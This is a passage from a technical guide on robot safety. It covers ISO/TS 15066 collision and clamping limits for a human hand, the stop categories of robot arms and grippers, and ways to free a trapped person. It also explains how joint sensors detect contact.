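This missing energy is in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*), so the two expressions must be equal:

½*μv*² = *F*²/(2*k*), which gives *v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

With the permitted force in place of *F*, the result is the highest speed at which the robot may hit the hand.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the hand, a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre (75,000 N/m). The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. The moving parts of a UR10e, a common mid-sized arm, weigh about 30 kg according to Svarny and colleagues, so with a tool and workpiece that together weigh 2 kg, its effective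 mass is 2 + 15 = 17 kg.

If the hand can recoil, 1/*μ* = 1/0.6 + 1/17, so *μ* is about 0.58 kg. The transient limit is 280 N, so the permitted speed is 280 / √(0.58 × 75,000), or about 1.34 metres per second, a normal walking pace. The robot carries about 15 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, but the hand's tissue absorbs only about half a joule because the hand is light and recoils.

A pinned hand cannot move away, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite. That makes 1/*m*_hand zero and *μ* equal to the robot's 17 kg. The permitted speed falls to 280 / √(17 × 75,000), or about 0.25 m/s. At 1.34 m/s, the speed permitted for a free hand, the model predicts a force of about 1,500 N on a pinned one.

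Even the 0.25 m/s limit is low enough only if the robot relaxes its push in time. In this model the force peaks about 24 milliseconds after contact, so the 280 N limit applies to the peak, but the force must be below 140 N by half a second after contact. If nobody can show that the robot will relax its push by then, it is more cautious to use 140 N from the start, which gives a speed limit of about 0.12 m/s. For a UR10e with no load, Svarny and colleagues calculated the two speed limits as 0.26 and 0.13 m/s.

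IBF Solutions lists the ceiling for the standard's reduced-speed function as 250 millimetres per second, which happens to match the 0.25 m/s in this example. At that speed, an arm with an effective mass of 60 kg would exert about 530 N on a pinned hand, so reduced speed alone does not make a heavy robot safe if it traps someone.

### Disputes about the formula

The most serious criticism is that the specification is too lenient about clamping. Zanella and colleagues argue that it lowers the permitted force for a clamped body part but leaves the part's mass in the formula unchanged, as though the part could still recoil. In the example above, a designer who did this would combine 140 N with a 0.6 kg hand and get a permitted speed of 0.67 m/s. At that speed, a pinned hand would receive about 760 N, more than five times the limit. They recommend treating the mass as infinite wherever clamping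 is possible. The correction matters most for the neck, arms and hands, which are light, so recoil helps them most. The argument is strong because it uses only the specification's own model, and anyone designing a gripper or a pressing tool should make the correction.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the formula's speed limit "severely conservative", partly because the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the hand do not bounce apart, whereas real collisions involve some bounce. But as Zanella and colleagues reply, the force peaks before any bounce, so the same limit follows without that assumption.

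Their other reason, the crude estimate of the robot's mass, is stronger. An arm's effective mass depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow. For the Franka Panda, a light research arm, Zanella and colleagues found that the specification's fixed estimate generally gave lower speed limits than a calculation for each posture. But in some postures the effective mass is larger than the estimate, so the speed limit based on that estimate is too high.

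Measurements support both sides to some extent. Svarny and colleagues recorded 2,250 collisions with three robot arms, with and without a soft protective skin, and in some cases an arm could move at up to four times the prescribed speed and still keep the impact force within the limit. The results depended on the direction of impact, the kind of stop and the robot's own reaction to the collision, so a designer cannot count on such a margin without measuring it. (A later section covers the instruments.)

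In the same experiments, the soft skin reduced the impact force in free collisions by about 40%. When the robot clamped the measuring device, however, Svarny and colleagues could not separate the effect of the skin from that of the robot's reaction. They also extended the formula to include the energy that a pad absorbs while it flattens. With this formula, a pad that compresses by 16 millimetres doubles the UR10e's permitted speed against a pinned hand from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s under the 140 N limit.

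### Slow grippers that squeeze hard

The speed formula leaves out the main danger of a gripper because it includes only the energy of motion. Suppose a gripper jaw with an effective mass of 0.1 kg closes at 5 centimetres per second. Its kinetic energy is about 0.0001 joules, roughly a thousandth of what hand tissue stores at 140 N, so its speed is within the formula's limit. But if the motor keeps pushing until the force reaches 300 N, the jaw can crush a finger however slowly it closed.

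An arm's motors can do the same thing after an impact. Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022), in *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*, therefore added the robot's collision sensitivity to the two-mass model and checked the result against collision tests with an arm made by ABB, their employer. In their model, the permitted speed depends on how readily the robot detects a collision.

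The simplest protection for people's fingers is a gripper that cannot squeeze hard. The half-kilogram bottle in the previous section needed about 5 N from each gripper finger, plus a margin, a small fraction of 140 N. Many tasks at a bench or in a kitchen need no more force. A gripper that must also open tight jars needs a stronger grip, but its designer could allow the higher force only after the robot has confirmed that the jar is in its jaws.

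The limit on force also has to be reliable. DGUV lets assessors rely on a force or speed limit during measurements only if the limit is a safety function. They must switch off other limits or assume the worst case, so with a learned policy the assessor should test the gripper at the greatest force the policy could command. A weak motor or a mechanical slipping clutch would be easier to justify, because no command from the policy can override it.

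### Where the numbers come from

The pressure limits and the force limits rest on different kinds of evidence. The pressure limits come from an experiment that DGUV commissioned at the University of Mainz. Researchers there tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body and recorded the pressure at which pain began. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, they applied the load slowly with a small, angular plunger.

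Each limit is the third quartile of the results, the value that three-quarters of the measured pain thresholds did not exceed. At that limit, about three-quarters of the volunteers would already have begun to feel pain. The pressure limits are therefore at or slightly above the pain threshold for most of the volunteers, although people sometimes describe power and force limiting as keeping contact below it.

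The force limits come from a survey of 180 published sources by DGUV's research institute. They are meant to keep injuries below level 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The table therefore lists two different thresholds side by side for the back of the hand, with pain starting at 190 N/cm² and injury at 140 N. The doubling for transient contact is based on two earlier publications. DGUV notes that these support a multiplier of at least two and usually more, and it considers the values sufficiently cautious.

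Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the limits preliminary because they depend on unverified data from the literature. Their study of 112 volunteers produced new limits for impacts and pinching by blunt and semi-sharp surfaces, which resemble real robot parts more closely than a single small plunger does. DGUV has sponsored similar follow-up work with the Fraunhofer research institute in Magdeburg and reports that the results have gone to the standards committees, but the 2025 edition kept the old values.

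In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han and colleagues (2022) pressed slowly on 29 points of the body in 40 men and recorded when pain started and the most the men could bear. Pain started below the ISO limits, and the most they could bear was above them. Very few of the men who reached that upper point had even minor bruising. If a robot briefly squeezes a healthy man at the limit, he should therefore expect some pain but probably no injury.

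Tests on volunteers have to stop before they do real damage, so researchers study injury in other ways. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han et al., 2024) describes experiments in which researchers struck pig skin, which has properties similar to human skin, and examined the tissue afterwards. These studies relate damage to the robot's effective mass, speed and shape. They can test collisions above the pain threshold, but dead tissue does not swell or bruise as a living hand does.

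### People the limits may not protect

Zanella and colleagues accept pain as a more cautious criterion than injury because pain normally starts well before damage does. For healthy adults and short contacts this seems right, and Han's volunteers had few bruises, which supports it. Pain is subjective and varies more between people than the load that breaks a bone, so some critics consider it a poor substitute for injury. Zanella and colleagues considered limits based on injury but found that most of the data come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little evidence about mild injuries in living people.

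The case for limits based on pain is less convincing for people whose bodies differ from those of the volunteers. An older person with thin skin, or someone who takes blood thinners, may bruise at a pressure that a healthy adult hardly notices. A person with nerve damage may feel no pain while the robot injures them. In these cases pain doesn't come before injury, so a limit based on it loses its safety margin.

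Children raise a similar difficulty because a seven-year-old's fingers are smaller than an adult's and their bones are still growing, and no one has shown how to scale the 140 N limit for them. ISO covers only working adults, but a designer of household robots must also account for children. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a safety claim should name the intended users, the task and the kinds of contact it permits. As an extreme example, they say that a robot working near a premature infant's head would need evidence specific to that infant's vulnerability.

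Until such evidence exists, the adult values are best treated as upper limits. Starting with the lowest grip force that does the job and justifying any increase is safer than starting at the 140 N the table allows.

### How long a squeeze may last

The clamping limit does not restrict how long the force can last. After the first half-second, a robot that presses on a hand with 139 N complies with the force limit even if it keeps pressing for an hour. The experiments cannot justify this, because recording when pain begins does not show how the same load affects a hand over a long period.

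Even modest pressure can do harm if it lasts. A systolic blood pressure of 120 millimetres of mercury is about 1.6 N/cm². The 2 cm² pad in the earlier example presses on the skin at 10 N/cm², about six times as much, and could cut off the blood supply to the tissue under it. This would probably be harmless for a second or two, but after an hour it could cause a serious injury, even though the pressure never exceeded a twentieth of the permitted limit.

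Zanella and colleagues also note that current standards pay little attention to sustained contact. Their main concern is that people may strain their muscles and joints when they carry or assemble things with a robot, but the criticism applies even more to a trapped hand. DGUV partly makes up for the missing time limit by requiring that a trapped person always has a way to get free. A designer should therefore not leave out the release just because the robot meets the force limit. The limit keeps the first moments of a clamping tolerable, but the robot or a rescuer still has to end it.

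Powered doors and gates are a useful comparison because they also trap people and their makers also rely on limiting force. In its guidance on doors, DGUV reports that they most often injure fingers and hands. It cites a German threshold of 150 N for static force, close to the 140 N for a clamped hand, and warns that a moving door's dynamic force can be considerably greater. Calibrate's *BS EN 12453:2017 Regulations* gives the limits in EN 12453, the European standard on powered doors, as 400 N for crushing and 1,400 N for impact.

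These peaks are well above the 280 N that the robot table allows for a hand, even though children and frail people use doors every day. Part of the reason may be that a door edge is broad and often has a rubber strip, and that people seldom get caught in one, while a worker beside a robot may have many contacts in a shift. The gap also shows that such limits reflect how much risk a committee will accept as well as what a hand can withstand. A designer who wants to borrow from door practice should check the standard for how quickly the force must fall after the peak, and to what level, because the peak figures alone don't determine how long a door may keep pressing.

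In the foreword to its 2017 edition of EN 12453, the British standards body BSI (2017) advises users not to rely solely on compliance with the standard. One concern of the British committee responsible for it is that a force test at one point does not reveal the force at points testers cannot reach, such as near a hinge. The same problem arises when testing grippers with pivoting jaws. If a jaw presses with 100 N at its tip, 8 centimetres from the pivot, the same motor torque produces 200 N at 4 centimetres. A gripper can therefore pass a test at the jaw tips and still exceed the limit for a finger that has slipped closer to the pivot.

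## Choosing what a stop does to the arm and the gripper

How the arm stops and whether the gripper stops the same way affect how hard a stopped robot presses on a trapped hand and how easily someone can lift the robot off. The designer has to specify how the arm and gripper each stop, and how someone can manually free a trapped person.

### The three stop categories

The stop categories in IEC 60204-1 differ mainly in when the motors lose power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. In its *Product manual* (2015) for the IRB 2600 industrial arm, ABB classes this as an uncontrolled stop because the motors can no longer slow the arm. The joints keep turning until friction from the brakes stops them. Doosan Robotics explains in *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* that its brakes are meant to hold a pose, not to slow the arm, and that frequent category 0 stops can wear them out.

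In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to a standstill, then the controller cuts the power and the brakes close. In a category 2 stop, the motors also stop the arm, but the power stays on and the motors hold the arm in place.

Category 0 is the crudest of the three stops but the most dependable, because it works even if the motors and their control electronics fail. Doosan Robotics puts the probability of a dangerous failure at 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for its category 0 function and 4.63 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 16 times higher, for its category 1 and 2 functions. If a category 1 or 2 stop fails to slow the joints as planned, the arm switches to category 0.

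An arm can also keep its power when people expect it to be off. According to Universal Robots' *Safe Brake System*, the company's UR Series arms check that the brakes have engaged before switching off the motors. If the brakes have failed, the motors stay on and hold the arm up until an operator powers it down in a controlled way. This prevents a fall, but it means rescuers cannot assume the motors are off just because someone has pressed the emergency stop.

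### A hand pinned under the arm

Suppose an arm comes down on a worker's hand, pins it against a bench and then stops. In the earlier collision example, the force on a pinned hand peaked about 24 milliseconds after contact, so a stop triggered by the contact comes too late to reduce the first peak much. The stop does affect how far the arm travels afterwards and what holds the arm in place.

In a category 0 stop, the motors stop pushing at once, but the arm coasts until the brakes grip and may drop slightly. On the Panda research arm, locking bolts catch in all seven joints when the power goes off, and its manufacturer, Franka Emika (2018), warns that the arm sinks a little as they catch. If a hand is underneath, this adds to the pressure on it.

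In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm before power is cut, so it normally travels less far than in a category 0 stop. Either way, the worker ends up under an unpowered arm with locked joints.

A category 2 stop leaves the motors on, so the arm can lift off as soon as the controller commands it to. (The next section covers robots that do this automatically.) Until then, the motors resist anyone who tries to push the arm away, and pushing hard can lock the arm in place. According to Franka Emika, the Panda's bolts lock it mechanically if it moves unexpectedly while it is supposed to be standing still.

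No stop category removes the force by itself. In the collision model, the hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so an arm that stops after compressing the hand by 2 millimetres keeps pressing on it with about 150 N. That exceeds the 140 N clamping limit, whether brakes or motors are holding the arm. Real flesh slowly gives way and the arm flexes, so the force would fall somewhat, but the hand would still be trapped.

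A category 2 stop leaves the motors on, so it is the quickest way to free a trapped hand if the controller is working properly. If a controller fault caused the accident, leaving the motors on is risky, and category 1 or 0 is safer, even though somebody then has to free the hand from a locked arm.

### Stopping on or off the path

In its *Product manual* (2022) for the CRB 15000, an arm for collaborative applications, ABB recommends category 1 stops and allows exceptions only for technical faults and unexpected movement during a standstill. One reason is that braking with the motors gives a repeatable stopping distance, because it does not depend on brake wear. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that slows down at 5 m/s² needs 10 centimetres to stop. If worn brakes can manage only half that deceleration, it needs 20. Contact forces that an integrator measured when the brakes were new could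 then be wrong. ABB adds that motor braking gives the shortest stop that does not risk overloading the arm's structure, and saves the brakes for holding.

For power and force limiting, ABB prefers a category 1 stop that leaves the programmed path. To stay on the path while slowing down, a robot has to coordinate its joints, so a joint that could stop sooner must keep moving with the others. If a person has pushed the arm aside, the controller may also push it back toward the path. In an off-path stop, the arm halts as fast as it can, which keeps the force down.

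This argument is a good one where a hand may be pinned, because the programmed path leads further into the hand. Staying on the path is more useful when the arm is moving among fixtures it might hit if it swerved. The designer should check whether an arm's stop keeps it on the path, since the category number alone is not enough to tell. ABB says the category 1 stop of its older IRB 2600 can keep to the path, and Universal Robots, in *Stop Categories*, defines category 2 as stopping "while maintaining the trajectory".

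The drawback of ABB's preference is that the arm cannot back away from the person on its own once a category 1 stop has cut the power. A designer who wants the arm to back away needs an off-path stop that leaves the motors on, and must show that the arm will not start pushing again.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The stop categories describe how a robot stops, while "emergency", "protective" and "normal" describe why. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has a separate heading for each. Normal stops are routine. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. A safeguard or safety function triggers a protective stop, for example when someone walks through a light curtain.

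The category of an emergency stop varies between arms. It is category 1 on Universal Robots' arms, according to the company's *Safety FAQ*, but category 0 by default on ABB's IRB 2600. It is also category 0 on the Panda, where the button cuts the mains supply to the controller.

Protective stops vary too. External devices such as light curtains trigger Universal Robots' "safeguard stop", which the company lists under category 2. It says an arm that exceeds a safety limit, such as the limit on force at the tool, stops by category 1 or 0. The motors therefore stay live when a worker steps through a light curtain, but the arm may be locked after it hits someone. Anyone writing rescue instructions has to know which of these applies.

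How the arm restarts matters as much as how it stops. An emergency stop lasts until someone resets it by hand, but a UR arm can resume automatically after a safeguard stop. If a hand is pinned under the arm when the light curtain clears, the arm could continue downwards. Wherever clamping is possible, the designer should therefore require a manual reset from a place with a clear view of the arm. Universal Robots reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 explicitly requires a safety-rated restart interlock, unlike the 2011 edition. In May 2026 the company's arms were still certified to the 2011 edition, and it aimed to have them certified to the new one by January 2027.

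Monitored standstill is a state, not a type of stop. The arm holds its position under power while a safety function checks that it does not move, so that a person can reach in and load a part. This protects people from an unexpected start but does not help someone whose hand is already under the arm.

### Power and commands for the gripper

Stopping an arm does not necessarily stop its gripper, which may have its own controller and power supply. Samson (2015), in *How to Handle Protective and Emergency Stops with Robotiq Grippers*, says integrators must link the arm's protective stop to the program that controls the gripper. Without this link, the jaws could keep closing after the arm stops.

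Samson suggests a loop in the robot's program that checks for the stop signal and halts the jaws. When the stop ends, the gripper resumes with its previous speed, force and target position. This works well for a half-finished grasp of a workpiece. But people often reach in during a stop, and if someone's finger is between the jaws when the stop ends, the gripper will close on it. A loop in an ordinary program is also not a safety function, so the designer cannot rely on it to protect anyone.

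How a gripper is wired may determine whether it drops its object in an emergency stop. Robotiq's *Maintaining Grip During Emergency Stop with E‑Pick* describes a vacuum gripper on a Universal Robots arm. An emergency stop cuts the gripper's power and the object falls if the gripper is powered through the connector at the arm's wrist, but the gripper keeps its vacuum and holds the object if a cable connects it to the controller instead. Because the same gripper and arm can be wired either way, a risk assessment that lists only their models doesn't give enough information to predict whether the object will fall.

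Some grippers have one power supply for the motor and another for the electronics. On most versions of SCHUNK's EGU electric gripper, the two circuits are completely separate. An integrator can therefore cut the motor's power with a safety relay, giving the gripper its own category 0 stop, while the electronics keep reporting the position of the jaws. The Modbus version lacks this separation, according to SCHUNK's *Assembly and Operating Manual EGU* (2025).

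The designer also has to decide what happens if the gripper loses contact with the controller. According to SCHUNK, the EGU goes into an error state and stops moving. It starts up in the same state when the power comes back, and stays still until the controller has acknowledged the error. This is sensible when the gripper is holding a steel part, but if it is holding a finger, a broken cable can leave it unable to open its jaws.

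### How grippers behave without power

When the power fails completely, the mechanism determines what the gripper does:

| Mechanism | The load | A trapped finger |
|---|---|---|
| Spring that opens the jaws | Falls | Comes free |
| Spring that closes the jaws | Stays | Stays trapped until someone pulls the jaws apart |
| Self-locking screw or worm drive | Stays | Stays trapped until someone turns the screw or removes a jaw |
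| Electric motor with a brake | Stays | Stays trapped until the brake releases |
| Backdrivable electric motor | May slip out as the grip weakens | Comes free if someone pulls the jaws open |
| Vacuum cup | Falls once air leaks in | There are no jaws, but the arm can still pin a hand under the cup |
| Electromagnet | Falls | Comes free if only magnetism was pinching it |
| Permanent magnet | Stays | Stays pinched between the magnet and a steel part |

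A compressed-air gripper can behave as described in the first or second row, depending on its springs. It can also hold for a while if a valve traps the air in its cylinder.

A screw locks itself for the same reason that a heavy box can sit on a ramp without sliding. The thread is a ramp wound around a cylinder. If the screw advances by a distance *L* per turn and has a diameter *d*, the slope of the ramp is *L* / (π*d*). Force on the jaws cannot turn the screw backwards as long as the coefficient of friction *μ* is greater than the slope:

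*μ* > *L* / (π*d*)

A screw 8 millimetres across that advances 2 millimetres per turn has a slope of about 0.08, so a friction coefficient of 0.15 is enough to lock it. If it advanced 10 millimetres per turn, the slope would be about 0.4, and anyone could push the jaws open, provided the motor and any other gears also turned easily. A worm drive, in which a screw turns a toothed wheel, works on the same principle. Grease and vibration reduce friction, so a screw that only just locks on a test bench may creep on a moving arm.

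All Robotiq grippers are self-locking, so they keep their position on an object when the power goes off. The Japanese manufacturer IAI sells a gripper that keeps its gripping force, and IAI's *RoboNet Operation Manual* gives two ways to remove the load without power. One is to turn a screw anticlockwise with a screwdriver, and the other is to take off one of the gripper's fingers. Either is acceptable for retrieving a workpiece, but if the gripper is crushing a person's finger, the injury can get worse while someone looks for a screwdriver.

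Spring-closed grippers can be easier for a trapped person to open. IAI America's *Removal of the gripped work part* describes a gripper whose springs hold the part after a power cut but still let a person move the fingers apart by hand. The designer can choose the strength of the spring. The half-kilogram bottle from the earlier example needs about 5 N from each finger, so a spring that provides 15 N has a threefold margin, and most people could pull the jaws apart with their free hand. For light objects, a weak spring therefore largely resolves the conflict between holding the load in a power cut and freeing a trapped hand. A weak spring cannot hold a 10-kilogram casting, which would need about 100 N from each finger before any margin.

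A self-locking drive holds the jaws in one position, so the force on a trapped finger falls as the flesh gives way. A spring of equal strength keeps squeezing because it closes the jaws further as the flesh yields. Some grippers combine the two effects. SCHUNK explains that in the strongest mode of its EGU gripper, an elastic element stores the force before a brake engages. The jaws can therefore keep squeezing with the motor off.

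The main risk with a backdrivable gripper is that it will drop its load. The fingers of the Panda's gripper lose power when the arm does, and Franka Emika notes that a person can free something jammed between them by pulling a finger open. An ordinary electric gripper may lose its hold without being easy to open. The Swiss company Afag warns that objects may fall from its GE-25-P, which grips less firmly when the power fails. Its *Assembly instructions GE-25-P* (2022) makes the operator responsible for ensuring a safe state.

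A letter in the order code distinguishes the M version of SCHUNK's EGU gripper, which maintains its grip, from the N version, which does not. SCHUNK's *PGR 6556*, a product page, advertises a brake that preserves force and position in a power failure. But the operating manual, which covers both versions, warns that the force decreases in a power failure and that the gripper may lose the workpiece. A designer should test the version installed on the robot before relying on either statement.

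Gripper catalogues can mislead because "safe" generally refers to the load. New Equipment Digest's *HRC-03 Cobot Gripper Allows Manual Guidance* promotes a gripper for collaborative applications as offering maximum safety, partly because its jaws lock themselves even in an emergency stop. Its force settings range from 50 to 190 N, and the highest is above the clamping limit for a hand. A patent called *Robot gripper passively locked* uses "fail-safe" for a mechanism that keeps a gripper from releasing an object when the power fails. Afag describes electronic products as "fundamentally not fail-safe" because the grip weakens, but a trapped person needs a weaker grip. Anyone comparing grippers should check whether "safe" refers to the load or to people.

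### Opening the jaws after an emergency stop

Some grippers have a documented release function. Robotiq's *Control* (2019), a chapter of the manual for its two-finger grippers, describes an "automatic release" for disengaging the gripper after the robot's emergency stop. Although it is called automatic, the robot's controller has to request it. The gripper then slowly moves its fingers to their mechanical limits, reports a fault, and must be reactivated before it can do anything else. The release overrides every other command except activation.

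Samson presents this as a way to drop a part in a safe place before production resumes. He recommends that the emergency stop also cut the gripper's power, which leaves the jaws locked on whatever they hold. He warns that a gripper that opened while the arm was still slowing down could throw the part and perhaps kill someone. Locking the jaws is right for a heavy part on a fast arm, but a finger caught in them stays there until someone restores the power and then sends the command to open.

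The function also has a direction setting. According to Samson, one value opens the fingers and the other closes them, so a program that sets the wrong value would tighten the grip on the person it is supposed to free. Restarting the gripper normally is also dangerous, because the fingers move to calibrate themselves during activation. An integrator using this function for rescue should give it a clearly marked button, fix its direction as open, and keep the gripper powered after an emergency stop.

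These grippers also have a re-grasp function: if an object slips, the gripper tries to close further, up to its target position. According to Robotiq, this function is on unless the requested force is at its lowest setting. A person who starts to wriggle a trapped finger free could therefore trigger another squeeze. Robotiq measured up to 220 N from the smaller model on hard materials and up to 115 N on the softest rubbers. The force on a finger is probably closer to the second figure, but the gripper can reach the first when it closes on something stiff, such as a ring or a bone near the surface.

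The emergency stop can open the gripper directly if the load is harmless. The designer would keep the gripper's power on just long enough for the jaws to open and then cut it, in effect a category 1 stop with an opening movement in place of the braking. The whole specification has to cover every event, including the ones in which nothing works. For the gripper that picks small parts from a shared bench, it might look like this:

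| Event | Arm | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | Finish the movement and hold still | Keep the part |
| Protective stop because someone has come close | Category 2, with a manual reset | Stop closing and wait for the reset |
| Protective stop because of unexpected contact | Stop off the path, with power on if the arm is to back away | Open |
| Emergency stop | Category 1 | Open, then lose power |
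| Lost communication | Category 1 | Open on a command stored in the gripper itself |
| Power failure | Brakes lock | A weak spring keeps the part, and a person can pull the jaws apart |

If the robot were carrying a casting over a walkway, almost every entry in the last column would be "hold". An annex to ISO's 2018 report on end-effectors gives examples of gripper designs and their safety performance, which can help an integrator judge how far to trust each entry.

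### Freeing a person by hand

Every automatic release can fail, so people also need a way to free someone if the robot doesn't let go. DGUV's guide requires that trapped people can always free themselves, for example with a switch that releases the holding brakes. It lists having no such means of escape among the hazards that employers should assess. The guide covers only industrial robots that use power and force limiting, but the principle also applies to a robot in a kitchen, where there may be nobody else to help.

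Many arms fall short of this. ABB's *Emergency safety information* (2021) describes how to release a person trapped by one of its arms. Someone presses an emergency stop, finds the brake release unit, holds down the button for a particular joint and moves the arm. The unit may be on the robot's base or on the controller, behind a protective plate. A worker with one hand pinned to a bench may be unable to reach it and would then need a colleague, or more likely two, because releasing the button immediately closes the brake again.

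Releasing the brakes also takes electricity, because a spring holds each brake closed. On the IRB 2600, an emergency stop leaves the brake-release circuits on so that someone can still release the brakes. In a power failure, however, the brake-release buttons don't work unless someone connects an external supply.

When the brakes open, the greatest danger is that the arm falls on the person. ABB warns that the joints may move very quickly and unexpectedly, and tells rescuers to make sure the arm's weight will not press harder on the trapped person. The moving parts of a UR10e, for example, weigh about 30 kg. If the arm is stretched out horizontally with its centre of mass half a metre from the shoulder joint, and a hand is under the tool a metre from the shoulder, releasing the shoulder brake puts roughly 30 × 9.8 × 0.5 / 1 = 147 N on the hand. That already exceeds the clamping limit, before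 adding any impact from the arm dropping.

Rescuers should therefore support the arm before they release anything. Hyundai Robotics, in *Movement without drive power*, advises holding the joint with a crane or similar device and training everyone who installs, uses or repairs the robot. According to ABB, only small robots are light enough for people to move by hand. Choosing a different joint can also help, because turning the wrist may lift the tool off a hand without lowering the rest of the arm. A label on the robot could show which joint to release for each likely accident, so that nobody has to work it out during a rescue.

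On some arms, rescuers can overpower the brakes instead. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* explains that each joint brake has a friction clutch, which slips when someone pushes or pulls the arm hard enough. This takes no tools or electricity, but the company restricts it to urgent emergencies and servicing, and limits the movement to 160 degrees. It also warns against trying to release the brake itself by hand.

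The farther from the joint someone pushes, the less force they need. If a clutch slipped at a torque of 100 newton-metres, a rescuer pushing 80 centimetres from the joint would need 125 N, while one pushing 20 centimetres away would need 500 N, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. Rescuers should push as far from the joint as they can. The trapped person often can't choose where to push, so a clutch that a strong colleague can overcome may still fail DGUV's test.

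If power is available, UR arms also have a gentler option called Backdrive. Someone switches the arm on and holds the button for Freedrive, the mode for guiding the arm by hand. The brakes then open where necessary. Universal Robots' *Backdrive* describes this as a way to move an arm that is close to colliding with something. The arm feels heavy in this mode, and a rescuer would have to know about it beforehand.

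Franka Emika's manual for the Panda ranks the ways to free a trapped person by urgency. If someone is in mortal danger, for example because they cannot breathe, people nearby should immediately push or pull the arm away. In less urgent cases, they can insert an unlocking tool at one of three marked joints or unscrew the arm from its base. The arm comes with two unlocking tools, and at least one should hang within reach of where a person could get caught. The manual also lists crushing as a hazard of unlocking the arm, for the same reason that ABB warns about the arm's weight.

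Designers can reduce the risk of trapping someone by putting brakes only where gravity would move something. According to Agilent's *Bravo Platform User Guide*, an emergency stop on the Bravo, a laboratory machine, lets people slide the head by hand in both horizontal directions while a brake holds it vertically. Someone whose hand was caught against the side of the head could push the head away, but the brake would keep a hand trapped underneath. Leaving joints unbraked is harder on a jointed arm, because most of its joints carry weight in at least some postures.

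### The three-position enabling switch

People who program or test a robot often stand within its reach while it moves. An enabling switch protects them by allowing movement only while they hold it in its middle position. If they let go or squeeze it fully, the robot stops. Universal Robots explains that the switch has three positions because a frightened person may do either. An ordinary hold-down button would stop the robot only when released.

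In 2017, DGUV explained that ISO's specification let designers of robots that limit power and force leave out the three-position switch if safety limits made every activity, including repair and programming, just as safe without it. DGUV doubted that the limits could normally achieve this, because users can change them and need protection while doing so. According to Universal Robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 makes the switch mandatory, and the company is phasing out its teach pendant without one by early 2027.

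The switch stops the robot but does not release anyone. Suppose a technician is holding it in one hand when the arm pins the other. The technician clenches the switch, and the arm stops with the hand still pinned. On a UR arm this is a safeguard stop, so the motors still have power and the technician could guide the arm away in Freedrive. But the technician would have to double-click the switch to its middle position and hold it there without squeezing too hard or letting go, which is hard for somebody in pain. A separate release button that responds to any push would be easier to use, provided the arm cannot drop when somebody presses it.

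The integrator also has to connect the switch to the gripper. Otherwise, if the jaws catch a finger and the technician clenches the switch, the arm may stop while the gripper keeps squeezing.

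## Detecting a clamped person and opening up

The manual releases in the previous section all need somebody to find a button, a tool or the right joint to push. A robot that detects for itself that it has clamped someone can react much sooner. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues argue that most real injuries from robots, and especially deaths, come from the crushing that follows an impact, not the impact itself. The controller can do nothing about the first blow, which lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds according to *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026). But the crushing continues as long as the motors push, so the controller can end it.

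### Sensing contact through the joints

A robot can detect contact without a touch-sensitive skin. Its sensors already measure each joint's position and either its motor current or its torque. A model of the robot's masses, weight and friction predicts how the robot should move under that torque. If it moves differently, something outside is probably pushing on it.

The usual way to make this comparison is a generalized-momentum observer. (An observer is a calculation that estimates something no sensor measures directly.) For a single joint, the momentum *p* is the joint's inertia times its speed, and it changes at a rate equal to the total torque. The observer adds up the torques it can account for and compares the result with the actual momentum:

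*r* = *k* × [*p* − *p*₀ − ∫ (*τ*_motor − *τ*_model + *r*) d*t*]

Here *p*₀ is the momentum at the start, *τ*_motor is the motor's torque, and *τ*_model is the torque that gravity and friction should absorb. The residual, *r*, is the estimate of the outside torque. The gain *k* sets how fast *r* approaches the true value. If the outside torque is constant, *r* covers 63% of the distance to that value in time 1/*k*.

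Suppose a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² swings horizontally at 1 radian per second, and its motor supplies just enough torque to overcome friction. Its momentum should stay at 0.5 kg·m²/s. A hand half a metre from the joint then pushes back with 20 N, a torque of 10 newton-metres. After 10 milliseconds the momentum has fallen to 0.4 kg·m²/s, a drop the model does not predict. With a gain of 20 per second, the residual has reached 1.8 newton-metres, equivalent to a force of 3.6 N at the hand. It takes 35 milliseconds to reach the equivalent of 10 N, a typical threshold for declaring a contact. The observer detects harder pushes sooner, and one of 100 N would cross the same threshold in about 5 milliseconds.

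The method also works after the joint has stopped. If the motor keeps pushing and the joint doesn't speed up, something must be pushing back just as hard, and the residual stays high for as long as the clamp lasts.

The advantage of using momentum, according to *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), is that the controller doesn't have to calculate accelerations from noisy measurements of position. For a whole robot, *p* becomes a list of momenta and the model has to include the torques that moving joints exert on each other, but the principle is the same.

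Raising the gain makes detection faster but also amplifies errors, so the robot may react to contacts that never happened. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) eases this trade-off by adding motion sensors to the robot's moving platform, though detection is only about 3 milliseconds faster.

The residuals also show roughly where the contact is. According to *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018), a contact produces residuals only in the joints between the base and the point of contact. A person's hand pressing on the robot's forearm therefore produces residuals in the shoulder and elbow but not the wrist.

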